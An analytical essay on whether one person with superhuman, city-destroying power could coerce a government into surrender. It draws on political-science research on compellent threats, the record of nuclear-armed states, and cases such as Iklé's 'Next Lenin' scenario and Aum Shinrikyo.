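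*Goliath's Curse* (Sechser 2010) gives another reason why strong states' threats often fail. A target that yields may look like an easy victim, so it has reason to resist now to discourage later demands. The threatener can compensate the target by asking for less or offering something in return, but strong states tend to underestimate how much compensation the target needs. Cebul and colleagues prefer a simpler explanation, that the target expects more demands whatever it does and so gains nothing by yielding. Their explanation fits a superhuman threatener better, because a reputation for toughness is of little use against someone nobody can hurt, although it might discourage other people from making threats.

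Sechser argues in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* that power may also lead threateners to demand too much. Suppose a person can demand either a ransom worth 20, which the government would pay with 90 percent probability, or the presidency, worth 100, which it would hand over with 30 percent probability. If the person loses 50 when the government refuses, demanding the ransom is worth 13 on average and demanding the presidency is worth −5. If the person loses only 10, because nobody can catch or hurt them, the averages are 17 and 23, so they should demand the presidency even though the government will probably refuse.

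### A promise nobody can enforce

States often keep promises because breaking them has consequences. Pauly expects threats between equals to be more reassuring than threats by the strong against the weak, because equals can punish each other for cheating. Nobody could punish a superhuman threatener, so this person seems to be the extreme case of the assurance problem.

In one respect, though, a single person is easier to trust than a state. Several of Pauly's examples involve punishments that the threatener failed to prevent. In 1940, a German commander threatened to bomb Rotterdam and the city surrendered, but his order to hold off reached the air base too late and the bombers attacked anyway. An American president may promise to lift sanctions, but Congress may not allow it. Someone acting alone doesn't need an air base or a legislature to cooperate, so ministers would have to judge only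 one person. But they would have to depend on that person's judgment for decades, through illness and old age.

A city-destroying weapon also makes it hard to offer partial safety. Pauly finds that promises of safety are more believable when each demand has its own punishment, so that a target can avoid some of the punishment by meeting some of the demands. A ruler with no other weapon would have to back every order with the same punishment. A government that obeyed nine decrees but failed to carry out a tenth might be in as much danger as one that obeyed none.

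Compliance would not disarm the threatener either. In 2016, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Turkey threatened to send Syrian refugees into Europe unless the European Union paid to support them in Turkey. Pauly points out that paying weakened this threat, because the money helped keep the refugees where they were. Handing over a state would strengthen the threat, because the threatener would keep the weapon and gain an army.

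The threatener does have a selfish reason to spare those who obey, because other countries will see no point in surrendering if obedient cities are destroyed anyway. In the survey experiment, a single kept agreement made people more willing to yield. A patient threatener could start with small demands and build a record of kept promises before asking for power.

This might reassure ministers that the city would survive, but they would still know little about what else they would lose. A ruler who wants a working country has good reason to leave its cities standing, but cannot promise to ask for nothing more, because ruling consists of making further demands. Cebul and colleagues cite the German chancellor Otto von Bismarck as a leader who earned a reputation for restraint, partly by taking no Austrian territory after defeating Austria. A threatener who asked for a ransom, then a change in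 the law and then the presidency would look more like China, which kept pressing Vietnam.

### Demands that grow

The harm of giving in therefore includes whatever the threatener will demand next. Suppose refusing carries a 5 percent risk of losing a city of a million people, or 50,000 expected deaths, and the threatener demands something only as bad as 10,000 deaths. If that were the only demand, the government should grant it. But if the government expects nine more like it, granting all ten would be as bad as 100,000 deaths, so it should refuse the first. A government that considered each demand separately might still grant all ten, because each would seem less harmful than the risk of refusing.

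Some concessions also make later demands harder to refuse. When Czechoslovakia gave up the Sudetenland to Germany in 1938, it lost its border fortifications along with the land. A government that handed over control of its police would lose its best means of capturing the person making the threat.

New demands can also prevent a deal that was within reach. In Pauly's account of the months before Pearl Harbor, Japan offered concessions to end the American oil embargo, but President Franklin Roosevelt responded with new conditions in September 1941 and ten more demands in November. Japanese leaders concluded that the United States would never lift the embargo, and chose war with a country they knew was far stronger.

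In *Reputations and Signaling in Coercive Bargaining*, Sechser (2018) examined more than 200 coercive threats and found that states give in more readily when they don't expect further challenges. In an earlier study, summarised by Cebul and colleagues, he found that states were more likely to resist threats from a state that was nearby, had attacked them before or could send its forces far from home. He acknowledged that the data could not prove that fear of future demands was the reason. If it was, every country would have reason to resist a person who could strike anywhere.

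A government might still grant a small demand to gain time. If investigators have a good chance of finding the threatener within a month, a modest ransom that postpones the deadline by a month may be worth paying. Ministers could also pretend to comply. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that threats are less attractive when the victim can pretend to surrender while secretly sabotaging what the threatener wants. Ministers might gain weeks by signing over the government and telling officials to work slowly, though at some risk to the city if the threatener found out.

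### Policies of never giving in

*Factors of extortion scenarios* gives an example in which two people, Alice and Bob, have $10,000 each. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money but cost her $500, and she threatens to press it unless he pays her $1,000. If Bob believes her, paying looks better than losing everything. But paying would also encourage other people to threaten him, so it may cost him much more than $1,000. If Alice had known that Bob would never pay, she would have had nothing to gain by threatening him.

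Refusing every threat can be the right policy even if giving in would be better in each individual case. Suppose a government known to give in would face ten threats in a generation, and giving in to each would do harm equivalent to 50,000 deaths. A government known to refuse would face only one threat, with a 40 percent chance of losing a city of a million people. The expected loss is then equivalent to 500,000 deaths from giving in and 400,000 from refusing. But when that one threat arrives, ministers could cut the immediate expected loss from 400,000 to 50,000 by giving in, so a threatener might doubt that they would stick to the policy.

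If the prize is large, a government has to seem very likely to refuse in order to deter a threat. The earlier threatener values ruling the country at 100 and counts destroying a city as a loss of 10. If this person would always destroy the city after a refusal, the threat is worth making when the chance of surrender is above about 9 percent, so the government would have to seem more than about 91 percent certain to refuse. For someone who could back down without losing anything, any chance of surrender would be enough, so the policy would not end bluffs.

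If the threatener could read people's intentions unusually well, a sincere policy of refusal might work better. *Factors of extortion scenarios* mentions an argument that when only one side can predict the other, the predictable side benefits, because its opponent can see that its commitments are real. If both sides can predict each other, the outcome is unclear, since the threatener might be the one to commit.

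A policy of refusal does not help once the threatener has set the weapon to fire at a deadline and will stop it only after a surrender. By then the policy has failed to prevent the threat, and keeping to it may lead to the destruction of a city. Nobody has faced a superhuman threatener before, so a government might have no known policy of refusal when the first demand arrived.

Governments also have trouble binding their successors. Parliament could pass a law against surrender, then repeal it in an afternoon if a city was at stake. If the cabinet refused to give in, the threatener could wait for an election or publicly offer to negotiate with the opposition.

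The public may also be divided over whether to surrender. Suppose the threatened city contains a million of the country's 50 million people, and surrender would do harm equivalent to 50,000 deaths, spread evenly across the country. The city's residents would bear a fiftieth of that harm, equivalent to 1,000 deaths, but almost all of the destruction if the threat were carried out. If everyone considered only their own interests, residents who trusted the threatener to spare the city in return should want to surrender once the risk of destruction exceeded 0.1 percent, while people elsewhere might see no reason to surrender at all. The threatener could appeal directly to the residents, who might then press the government to give in.

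Divisions can also work against the threatener. If ten provinces must all submit, each may hold out, hoping the others will give in, and a province that obeys may still suffer because another refused. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that, for these reasons, several targets might be harder to extort together than one. Threatening them one at a time would be easier, unless they had agreed to punish anyone who threatened any of them.

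Kidnapping policies show how hard it is for governments to refuse demands collectively. The major Western powers signed a G8 commitment not to pay ransoms to terrorists, but according to *Factors of extortion scenarios*, only the United States and Britain have kept to it. In 2014, Islamic State killed American and British hostages and freed several from continental Europe, whose governments reportedly paid. Refusing to pay did not save the hostages. It is harder to establish whether refusal protects other travellers, because kidnappers often seize whichever foreigners they can reach. A government also risks far fewer lives by refusing a kidnapper than by refusing a person who can destroy a city, so its record on hostages is weak evidence of how it would respond to that person.

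### Whether self-government has a price

All these calculations treat the loss of self-government as equivalent to some number of deaths. Part of that loss is easy to count this way, because a new ruler might kill people. But some citizens would say that saving any number of lives could not justify giving up the right to govern themselves. For them, *c* has no upper limit, and no threat against a city could succeed.

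People sometimes accept a loss to avoid terms they resent. Sechser bases his bargaining model on the "ultimatum game", in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and both get nothing if the other refuses. Players often reject offers they consider unfair. But it is much easier to refuse on principle when the loss is a few dollars than when it is a city.

*Coercion, Survival, and War* attributes many failures of coercion to a mismatch between threats and demands, for example when a demand is so severe that conceding it is itself dangerous. Pauly makes a similar point about demands for regime change: "Targets do not commit suicide for fear of death." That may be true of leaders who expect to die once they lose power. But most citizens would expect to survive a surrender, so they might accept terms their leaders would not.

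Finland and the Netherlands responded differently to powerful invaders in the Second World War. In 1939, Stalin demanded a naval base, several islands and a border further from Leningrad. Finland refused, and he invaded, intending to install a puppet Communist regime, according to UVA Batten's *Putin is discovering that overwhelming military power can be a curse*. The war killed perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers, according to a figure Sechser cites. Finland ceded more land than Stalin had demanded, but kept its own government. The Dutch army surrendered within hours of the bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940, after Germany threatened to bomb Utrecht too. Neither case shows the effect of a threat alone, because the Finns could hope to hold off the invaders and the Dutch were already losing on the ground. But both countries seem to have considered what further fighting could achieve, which suggests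 that they weighed self-government against lives.

Ministers who would send an army to fight an invader might be unwilling to risk the same number of deaths by refusing a threat. Soldiers who die for self-government can help to defend it, but the residents of a threatened city could only wait, and many would be children who had no say in the decision.

An absolute refusal is easiest to defend when the threat is to kill only part of a society, because the survivors would still govern themselves. If the threat is to kill everyone, carrying it out would end self-government too. Someone who valued self-government above any number of lives might then choose to submit, since a conquered people may one day win back its freedom. The people could hope to outlive an ordinary tyrant, but not one whose enhanced body did not age.

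## What the record of nuclear-armed states shows

Ten states have built nuclear weapons, and some of their leaders have been able to destroy whole cities within hours. If that power were enough to make others obey, these states should have got their way far more often than other states. Political scientists disagree about whether nuclear weapons help a state get its demands met, but even those who think they do find that nuclear-armed states often fail.

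### More than 200 threats

The broadest test is in *Standoffs*, a chapter of Sechser and Fuhrmann's (2017) book on nuclear coercion. It uses a list of 210 compellent threats that states made between 1918 and 2001. All were threats of military force, made either in words or through actions such as troop manoeuvres. The list leaves out demands between states already at war. Because several states sometimes made a threat together, the list contains 242 pairs of threatener and target, and the chapter calculates success rates from those pairs.

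Sechser and Fuhrmann counted a threat as successful only if the target voluntarily met every demand and the threatener did not have to use force. The American-led ultimatum to Iraq before the 1991 Gulf War counts as a failure because Iraq ignored it and the coalition had to drive Iraq out of Kuwait by force.

Nuclear-armed states did worse than others:

| Who made the threat | Success rate |
|---|---|
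| States with nuclear weapons | 20 percent |
| States without nuclear weapons | 32 percent |
| States with nuclear weapons, against targets without them | 16 percent |
| All other cases | 33 percent |

These gaps may reflect other differences between the groups. Sechser and Fuhrmann's statistical model controls for the stakes, the balance of conventional forces, past conflict between the two sides and shows of force during the crisis. It predicts that threats succeed 41 percent of the time when the threatener has no nuclear weapons and 29 percent of the time when it has them, a difference that is not statistically significant. Larger arsenals did not make success more likely either. The result held under looser definitions of success, which counted threats as successful even if the target complied only partly or if fighting killed fewer than 100 people on the target's side.

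Sechser and Fuhrmann conclude that nuclear weapons add little or nothing to a state's ability to coerce. The political scientist Kyle Beardsley objects in a set of reviews of their book (Trager, Beardsley and colleagues 2020, *Roundtable XI-15*) that standard statistical tests are designed to detect an effect and cannot confirm that there is none. Nuclear-armed states succeeded in ten of about fifty attempts at coercion. Even if every attempt were independent, that would be consistent with an underlying success rate anywhere from about 11 to 33 percent. The weapons might slightly help or somewhat hinder coercion, but the figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that governments usually give in to a state that could destroy their cities.

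The ten successes came from seven crises, and in five of those nobody even hinted at a nuclear attack. The exceptions were Suez in 1956 and Cuba in 1962. Many of the failures involved demands that the target could have met without giving up much. In 1979, for example, American threats did not persuade Iran to release the hostages at the US embassy in Tehran.

None of these nuclear-armed states demanded to govern its target. The closest demands were for the target to change its leaders, and they had mixed results. Haiti's military rulers agreed in 1994 to let the elected president, Jean-Bertrand Aristide, return, but by then an American invasion force was on its way. Manuel Noriega refused to give up power in Panama in 1989, and the United States invaded to remove him.

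### Why nuclear weapons might add so little

Sechser and Fuhrmann give three reasons for these results: nuclear weapons are poor tools for taking things, using them would have severe consequences for the threatener, and what the threatener wants is seldom worth those consequences.

Sechser and Fuhrmann illustrate all three with Kashmir, which India and Pakistan both claim. Pakistan could not sensibly use nuclear weapons to take the territory, because it would kill people it regards as its own and might make parts of the land uninhabitable. It could threaten New Delhi instead, but carrying out the threat could bring sanctions, isolation and even foreign military intervention. Pakistan has also lived without the disputed territory for decades, so Indian leaders have good reason to doubt that it would risk those consequences.

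A state could in principle create a growing risk of disaster, as Schelling suggested, but Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that leaders dislike giving up control. They also found little sign that nuclear weapons make states bolder. When they issued threats, nuclear-armed states made a show of force in about 78 percent of cases and other states did so in 74 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

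In the roundtable, Nina Tannenwald argues that this explanation rests mainly on the expected backlash, which depends on people regarding nuclear attacks as illegitimate. If that attitude weakened, nuclear threats might become more useful. Dan Reiter thinks they may already be useful in rare emergencies.

### Whether difficult disputes hide an advantage

Taking on harder disputes does not seem to explain why nuclear-armed states fail more often. Sechser and Fuhrmann found that 51 percent of nuclear-armed states' demands concerned territory or leadership, the issues governments usually care about most, compared with 72 percent of other states' demands. Nuclear-armed states had no consistent advantage whether the stakes were high or low. The researchers got much the same result from a model that estimated both whether a state would make a threat and whether the threat would work.

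Some targets might also give in quietly before anyone threatens them, and those successes would never appear on the list. To look for them, Sechser and Fuhrmann examined disputes in which one side acquired nuclear weapons partway through, because any later concession would be visible. They say these cases also make it less likely that they missed successful coercion.

Beardsley has two further objections. States that struggle to get their way may be more likely to build nuclear weapons, in which case their poor record would be weak evidence that the weapons don't help. A state may also demand more once it has the weapons, so it could gain more overall without succeeding more often.

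Sechser and Fuhrmann answer the first objection by arguing that most states built the bomb because they feared blackmail. Mao Zedong began China's programme mainly in response to American nuclear threats in the early 1950s, and China did not start a campaign of coercion after its first test in 1964. They answer the second objection with their comparison of stakes. But that comparison sorts demands into only two broad groups, so it could miss a state that demanded a whole province instead of a border post.

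### Studies that reach a different answer

*Winning with the Bomb* (Beardsley and Asal, 2009) studied international crises from 1945 to 2000 and found that nuclear-armed states were more likely to prevail against states without nuclear weapons, and that those crises tended to be shorter.

Kroenig (2013) studied crises between nuclear-armed states and concluded that the side with more warheads had the advantage. It would expect to suffer less in a nuclear war, so it could run a greater risk of one. In the earlier formula for resolve, *g*/(*g* + *e*), a larger arsenal lowers *e*, the loss in a disaster. If winning is worth 100 and the larger arsenal cuts that loss from 900 to 400, the highest risk worth running rises from 10 percent to 20 percent.

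The two sides disagree largely because they count different things. Kroenig, like Beardsley and Asal, used a database of crises that records who came out ahead, whether or not anyone made a demand. According to *Standoffs*, about 85 percent of those crises contain no coercive threat. The database lists the 1964 hostage crisis in the Congo as an American victory over the Soviet Union because American aircraft carried Belgian paratroopers to rescue the hostages and Moscow complained. It also counts the Gulf War as a success for the United States, while Sechser and Fuhrmann's list counts the ultimatum before the war as a failure.

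In *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority, Part III* (2013), Sechser and Fuhrmann objected that Kroenig had turned 20 crises into 52 observations, partly by recording the same event once as a victory and once as a defeat. They also objected that he had treated the Soviet Union as superior to Britain and France in the Berlin crisis of 1961, although the American arsenal protected both countries. They said the effect of superiority disappeared once they took alliances into account.

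Kroenig (2013), in *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority for Crisis Bargaining, Part IV*, replied that each state needs its own entry in the data because both sides in a crisis can fail. By his count, states with the superior nuclear arsenal achieved their basic goals 53 percent of the time, and states with the inferior one 15 percent. He added that allies are not always on the same side, as when the United States pressed Britain and France to leave Suez.

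Kroenig also distrusted the other list because some of its results suggested that militarily weaker states make more successful threats. Sechser and Fuhrmann answered that powerful states often have trouble coercing others, as Sechser had argued in *Goliath's Curse*, and that researchers should not reject data because its results are surprising.

Later work has weakened the case for superiority. Logan's *The Nuclear Balance Is What States Make of It* (2022) argues that warhead counts omit much of a state's nuclear capability, including its leaders' beliefs about the balance. According to Air University's *Disentangling from Nuclear Superiority Brinkmanship Theory*, superiority was not a significant factor when Logan reworked Kroenig's models. *Survivability Not Superiority*, by Higgins et al., found that Kroenig's result did not hold when the data were coded in other reasonable ways. Ruiz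 and Preble's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) objects that the theory treats weapons designed to deter as if they could also extract concessions.

Beardsley and Asal's finding is more relevant to a person with superhuman powers, whose target would have no comparable weapon. But a state can prevail in a crisis by winning a conventional war or deterring an attack, so their finding does not show that targets gave in to threats. Bell and Macdonald suggest in *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) that studies disagree partly because nuclear crises work in different ways, so their results depend on which cases they include.

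### Threats nobody expected

Downes and Glaser argue in *Compelling with the Bomb* (2024) that most of this research reveals little about nuclear threats because few of its cases contain one. Sechser and Fuhrmann's data include 50 cases in which a nuclear-armed state made a demand, and Downes and Glaser found nuclear threats in only 6 of them. They then searched the period since 1945 for demands for change backed by an open or implicit threat to use a nuclear weapon. They found ten such threats and judged that three had contributed to success: an American threat to Japan in 1945, an American threat to the Soviet Union over Cuba in 1962, and the second of two Soviet threats to China in 1969. With so few cases, the underlying success rate could be from about 11 to 60 percent.

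In most disputes, each side knows about the other's weapons from the start. Governments that would give in to a nuclear threat tend to avoid the dispute or leave it early, so those that remain are unusually determined, and the size of the arsenals no longer predicts who will win. The outcome depends on what each side does during the crisis to show how much it cares. But a government that did not expect a nuclear threat could not have considered it when deciding whether to enter the dispute, so a large advantage in weapons should help the side making the threat. Downes and Glaser develop the same argument in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* (2026).

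Japan is the clearest case of a state surprised by a new weapon. Its leaders did not know the atomic bomb existed until the United States destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, killing at least 70,000 people in the initial blast. President Harry Truman then threatened "a rain of ruin from the air" unless Japan surrendered. On 9 August the United States bombed Nagasaki and the Soviet Union invaded Japanese-held Manchuria. Most of the Japanese cabinet expected more atomic attacks, but it remained divided until Emperor Hirohito intervened. Japan accepted the Allied terms on 15 August. Historians still dispute whether the atomic bombings or the Soviet invasion mattered more.

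A person with superhuman powers would almost certainly surprise the first government they threatened, as the atomic bomb surprised Japan, so Japan is a more worrying precedent than most of the cases on Sechser and Fuhrmann's list. But Japan was already losing a long war against a country that could invade it, and every later target would know about the person's powers.

In 1956, the Soviet Union told Britain and France to stop their attack on Egypt and hinted that it might hit them with rockets. The threat came as a surprise, but that did not help the Soviet Union much. It had little at stake and lacked the means to carry out the threat. British leaders did not seem very worried, and most scholars think American economic pressure ended the attack.

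The Soviet Union's dispute with China in 1969 shows how much effort it can take to win a small concession. After Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on a disputed river island in March, the Soviet Union wanted China to resume talks about the border. In June, Soviet bombers practised attacks on mock-ups of Chinese nuclear sites, but Mao doubted that the Soviets cared enough about the border to fight a nuclear war over it. In August, Soviet diplomats asked other governments how they would react to a strike on China's nuclear facilities, and the head of the CIA leaked the news. China began evacuating people and industry from its cities, and in October it agreed to talk. It then refused to give up any territory. Downes and Glaser call the threat a success because the Soviet Union had demanded only talks, while Sechser and Fuhrmann consider it a feeble success at best.

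### The American monopoly

During the four years of the American nuclear monopoly, Bernard Baruch, who advised Truman on nuclear policy, believed that "America can get what it wants if she insists on it." But the Soviet Union tightened its control over Eastern Europe, rejected Baruch's plan for international control of atomic energy and blockaded West Berlin in June 1948. Communist forces won most of mainland China in the same period.

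Sechser and Fuhrmann list no American compellent threats, successful or not, between the end of the Second World War and the first Soviet nuclear test in August 1949. The United States therefore mostly made no nuclear demands in those years, rather than making demands that others refused.

American officials sometimes hoped that the bomb would help without an explicit threat. At a conference in London in September 1945, Secretary of State James Byrnes expected it to make the Soviets more accommodating. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, joked about whether Byrnes had a bomb in his pocket, and the conference ended without agreement. During the Berlin blockade, the United States sent B-29 bombers to Britain, although the ones it sent could not carry atomic bombs. It supplied the city by air for nearly a year until the Soviet Union lifted the blockade. Truman later claimed to have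 forced Soviet troops out of northern Iran in 1946 with an ultimatum, but historians have found no record of one.

One explanation for this restraint is that the United States had less power than its monopoly suggests. It had about 9 bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948, and a large team needed about two days to assemble each one. Its armed forces had shrunk from about 12 million people to 1.5 million, and Soviet troops might have responded to an attack by overrunning Western Europe.

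In 1949, an American military committee studied a plan to drop atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack could kill 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, but would not by itself make the country surrender. The Soviet Union had recently lost more than 20 million people in the war against Germany. If its leaders considered giving up Eastern Europe as bad as a million deaths, they should have refused a demand to do so unless they thought the chance of an attack was above their critical risk of about 37 percent.

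American leaders also chose not to use all the power they had. Truman told advisers in 1948 that the bomb was not an ordinary military weapon because it wiped out women, children and unarmed people. The philosopher Bertrand Russell and others suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war if it refused international control of atomic weapons, but Truman never adopted such a policy. Most Americans wanted their soldiers home, and few wanted to govern Russia.

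American restraint probably owed more to weakness than to choice in 1946, and more to choice in 1949, when the United States had about 170 bombs. A person with superhuman powers might have neither Truman's scruples nor his small stockpile, so the American monopoly is weak evidence that such a person would fail. Stalin's response is more relevant. He said publicly in 1946 that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves, while his scientists worked urgently to build one. A threatened government has good reason to look unimpressed while it tries to end the monopoly.

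### North Korea's protection

North Korea first tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. By the end of 2017, it had conducted six tests and flown missiles that appeared able to reach the American mainland. President Donald Trump threatened it with "fire and fury" that year but did not attack. North Korean officials have cited Qaddafi's overthrow as a reason to keep their nuclear weapons.

The wider record suggests that nuclear weapons protect their owners. In *Nuclear weapons as shields* (2009), Beardsley and Asal found that opponents of nuclear-armed states were less willing to use violence in crises between 1945 and 2000. They also found that the weapons had little effect on how often crises occurred.

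Nuclear weapons have made attacking North Korea more dangerous, but it is hard to say how much protection they have added. Nobody invaded the country between the end of the Korean War in 1953 and its first nuclear test. In 1994, the United States considered bombing its main nuclear site, but American officials feared a war in which North Korean artillery could devastate Seoul. China is also bound by treaty to defend North Korea.

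The weapons have been less useful for extracting concessions. At a summit in Hanoi in 2019, Kim Jong Un offered to close the country's main nuclear site if the United States lifted the most important sanctions. Trump refused and left without a deal. Kim had already gained prestige from meeting an American president, as well as a pause in some large American and South Korean military exercises. The exercises later resumed, and American troops are still in South Korea.

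Downes and Glaser classify North Korea's threats of 2013, 2016 and 2017 as deterrence. Mike Pompeo, then head of the CIA, suggested in 2018 that Kim Jong Un might also want the weapons for coercion, but Sechser and Fuhrmann note that Kim had promised in 2016 not to use them first unless hostile forces invaded with nuclear weapons. A law passed in 2022 is much less restrictive than that promise. It allows North Korea to strike first in several situations and requires an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers the command of its nuclear forces. A rival that tried to end the regime by killing Kim might therefore trigger a nuclear strike.

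North Korea shows how a dictator might use nuclear weapons to keep foreign armies away. But the Kim family had ruled for almost sixty years before the first test, with the help of an army, a party and a large security service, so the weapons did not create the dictatorship.

### Russia's threats over Ukraine

When Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, President Vladimir Putin warned that anyone who interfered would face consequences they had never seen. Perkovich (2026) reports that the broadcaster Voice of America counted 135 Russian nuclear threats between that day and 17 December 2024. The German Institute for International and Security Affairs compiled a 257-page index of such statements and the responses to them, which covers events only up to June 2023.

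The threats may have helped keep other countries' armies out of the war. NATO sent no troops to fight and refused to enforce a no-fly zone, and President Joe Biden said a direct clash with Russia would mean a third world war. But NATO had no treaty obligation to defend Ukraine, and Biden had ruled out sending American troops to fight there before the invasion began. Keeping NATO out also required deterrence rather than compellence.

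Fear of escalation also seems to have delayed some weapons deliveries to Ukraine. Western governments hesitated for months over tanks, fighter aircraft and long-range missiles before supplying all three. The United States did not let Ukraine fire longer-range American missiles into Russia until November 2024. Officials also gave other reasons for delay, such as small stockpiles and the time needed for training, so nobody can say how much of the delay Russia's threats caused. Perkovich describes a dispute in which some commentators say Russia was bluffing and the West should have done more to help Ukraine win, while others worry that too little caution could lead to nuclear war.

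Russia's nuclear threats did not make Ukraine surrender, stop the West from arming Ukraine, or secure the territory Russia claimed to have annexed. In September 2022, Putin declared four Ukrainian regions part of Russia, promised to defend Russian territory by all available means and said he was not bluffing. Ukrainian troops retook the town of Lyman the day after the annexation ceremony and the city of Kherson in November. In August 2024 they entered the Kursk region, which is internationally recognized as Russian. Russia responded with conventional weapons.

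Downes and Glaser think American officials began to take the danger of Russian nuclear use more seriously once the invasion had stalled, because Putin then had more to lose and fewer other ways to win. They do not rule out that a future threat might force Ukraine to make limited concessions. But the many warnings that Russia did not carry out probably made later ones easier to dismiss. A ruler who relied on threats but often failed to carry them out would have the same problem.

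### From a state to one person

In their reply to the reviewers, Sechser and Fuhrmann say nuclear blackmail might succeed if the threatener has weak conventional forces, sees the dispute as vital to its survival and expects little backlash. States rarely meet all three conditions, but one person with a city-destroying power might, so the record of states does not automatically apply to that person.

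The person's stakes could make the threat more believable, though perhaps not at first. Someone who wants to become president can live without the presidency, just as Pakistan can live without more of Kashmir. But after announcing the threat, the person would face capture and perhaps death, so would have far more to gain from winning. Sechser and Fuhrmann say India would have to take a Pakistani nuclear threat seriously if Indian troops were marching on Islamabad. By then the person's threat would be more believable than most nuclear threats, but the demand to hand over the whole government would still be harder to accept than almost any in the recorded cases.

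The person's threat is also stronger because they have no home to retaliate against, though this advantage may be smaller than it seems. Nuclear-armed states whose targets had no nuclear weapons faced no nuclear retaliation from them, yet these states succeeded only 16 percent of the time.

States are also restrained by their allies and trade, because a nuclear attack would bring sanctions and drive friends away. One person has no trade or alliances to lose, which makes the threat more believable. If Tannenwald is right that backlash explains most of the failures, this difference limits what we can learn from the record about individuals more than any other. The person's advantage would shrink once they had a country to run.

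A state's leader also depends on people who might refuse. During the Cuban missile crisis, a Soviet submarine captain reportedly wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo at American ships, but another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, refused. A person with superhuman powers needs nobody else's consent to attack, which makes the threat stronger. But advisers can also calm an angry leader or correct a mistaken one, so without them the promise to spare a city that complies is weaker.

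A state that could get what it wants with ordinary troops has little reason to use nuclear weapons, so its nuclear threats are hard to believe. A person with no troops would avoid that problem. But troops also let a state carry out smaller threats, take some of what it wants directly, and limit the fighting. *Threading the Needle* (2025) recommends that American leaders who want to put conventional pressure on a nuclear-armed rival prepare plans that stay within geographic limits or spare certain military targets. Someone who could only destroy cities would have none of these options.

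A lone ruler's lack of troops would matter most after a surrender. After Japan surrendered, hundreds of thousands of Allied soldiers arrived to occupy the country and make sure its government followed orders. A government that surrendered to one person would still have its own soldiers, police and officials, and the new ruler would have to rely on them.

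## Individuals and small groups who threatened mass destruction

Fred Iklé, an American strategist who held a senior Pentagon post under Ronald Reagan, came closer than anyone else in print to arguing that a private person could become a dictator by using weapons of mass destruction. He made his case first in "The Next Lenin" (*The National Interest*, 1997) and later in a book.

### Iklé's scenario

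Iklé imagined a leader as patient and ruthless as Lenin, who wanted to rule and would reject any attack that did not serve that aim. He thought American strategists had mistakenly planned for governments that feared retaliation and for less capable terrorists, who might do great harm but would bungle most of what they tried.

Lenin could seize power in 1917 because the First World War had demoralised Russia's army and brought its people close to starvation, and a first revolution had overthrown the old political order. Iklé's leader would not need another world war, because a few weapons of mass destruction could cause a similar collapse.

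The leader would divide the organisation in two. Secret cells would hold the weapons and kill on command. A lawful party or campaign group would recruit supporters, publicly criticise the government and appear unconnected to the killers. When the police searched for the weapons, the lawful branch would sue them, organise demonstrations and accuse them of discriminating against ethnic minorities.

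Nuclear retaliation would be useless against people living inside the country. Iklé doubted that the police would do much better, since Britain had spent more than 25 years trying to stop the IRA with some of the best intelligence services in the world. Like Huemer, he thought that only a police state could fully control such weapons. The government would therefore abandon civil rights and constitutional principles one by one, which would destroy its legitimacy. It would eventually collapse, and the lawful branch would impose a new order.

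The person in the original example acts alone, makes an open demand and hopes never to carry out the threat. Iklé's leader depends on an organisation and uses the weapons early, perhaps destroying half a city. The leader also hides their role in the attack and may blame political opponents, as the Nazis blamed the communists for the Reichstag fire in 1933.

An attacker who stays hidden is less likely to be arrested, but will also find it harder to coerce a government. If nobody knows who destroyed half a city or why, ministers don't know what concessions would stop the attacks. If a lawful party announces what would stop them, detectives will investigate how it knew.

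Iklé's main real-world example was Sinn Féin, the Irish party linked to the IRA. Bombings strengthened its bargaining position largely because everyone knew about the link. The Belfast Agreement of 1998, reached the year after Iklé's essay, gave Sinn Féin a place in a shared government. This was a large concession but far from dictatorship. Northern Ireland remained part of the United Kingdom, and the IRA later gave up its weapons.

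Iklé admitted that terrorist campaigns against democracies in the twentieth century had hardly ever caused more than minor political change, but argued that every kind of injury becomes fatal beyond some threshold, which ordinary bombs had never reached. Nobody knows where that threshold is. German bombing killed more than 40,000 British civilians in the Blitz without bringing down the government, but the British had a known enemy to unite against.

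Iklé's *Annihilation from Within* (2006) describes a faster imagined plot. According to Leiken's 2007 review, *Event Horizon*, an aspiring dictator places followers inside the government and then anonymously sets off two nuclear bombs, for example on Capitol Hill and at a metro station in central Washington. The explosions kill the country's leaders, and more violent followers take over in the panic.

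Leiken asks whether Iklé's plot borrows too much from Lenin to be convincing today, but then largely defends it. His main evidence is Hizb ut-Tahrir, an Islamist party that tries to place its members in governments, armies and businesses. A former member told Leiken that it had about 8,500 members in Britain. By Leiken's account, though, the party had no bomb and did not endorse violence as a way to take power, and it has never governed a country. The party's example shows that a movement can try to infiltrate a state, which is the least doubtful part of the plot.

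A more practical objection is that somebody would probably discover the plot. In *An Interview with Fred Iklé* (Columbia University Press), Iklé accepted that this was "perhaps likely" in a country with good intelligence and sensors that could find nuclear bombs, but said that the United States had lagged far behind in developing such sensors. The police could also recruit members of the group as informers. If each of 50 members had a 2 percent chance of informing in a given year, the chance that at least one did would be about 64 percent. Someone acting alone would avoid this danger, but would have no followers to take over afterwards.

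### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult led by Shoko Asahara, had much of what Iklé's leader would need. History of War's *Aum Shinrikyo Cult/Terrorist Organisation* gives estimates of the cult's assets that range from $300 million to $1 billion. The cult sold cheap computers and recruited scientists and graduate students in physics, chemistry, biology, medicine and electrical engineering. *The Aum Shinrikyo yoga cult*, a 2013 post on ephesians511blog, puts its assets above $1 billion and its worldwide membership at 40,000 to 60,000, with about three times as many members in Russia as in Japan. The post appears to reproduce a 1995 study by US Senate staff, so its figures may be more reliable than those in a typical blog post.

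Asahara also wanted to rule. In 1990 he and 24 followers stood for parliament, and all lost. In June 1994 the cult announced its own government with Asahara as "sacred ruler", according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*. At about the same time, members released the nerve gas sarin in the city of Matsumoto, killing seven people and injuring more than 500.

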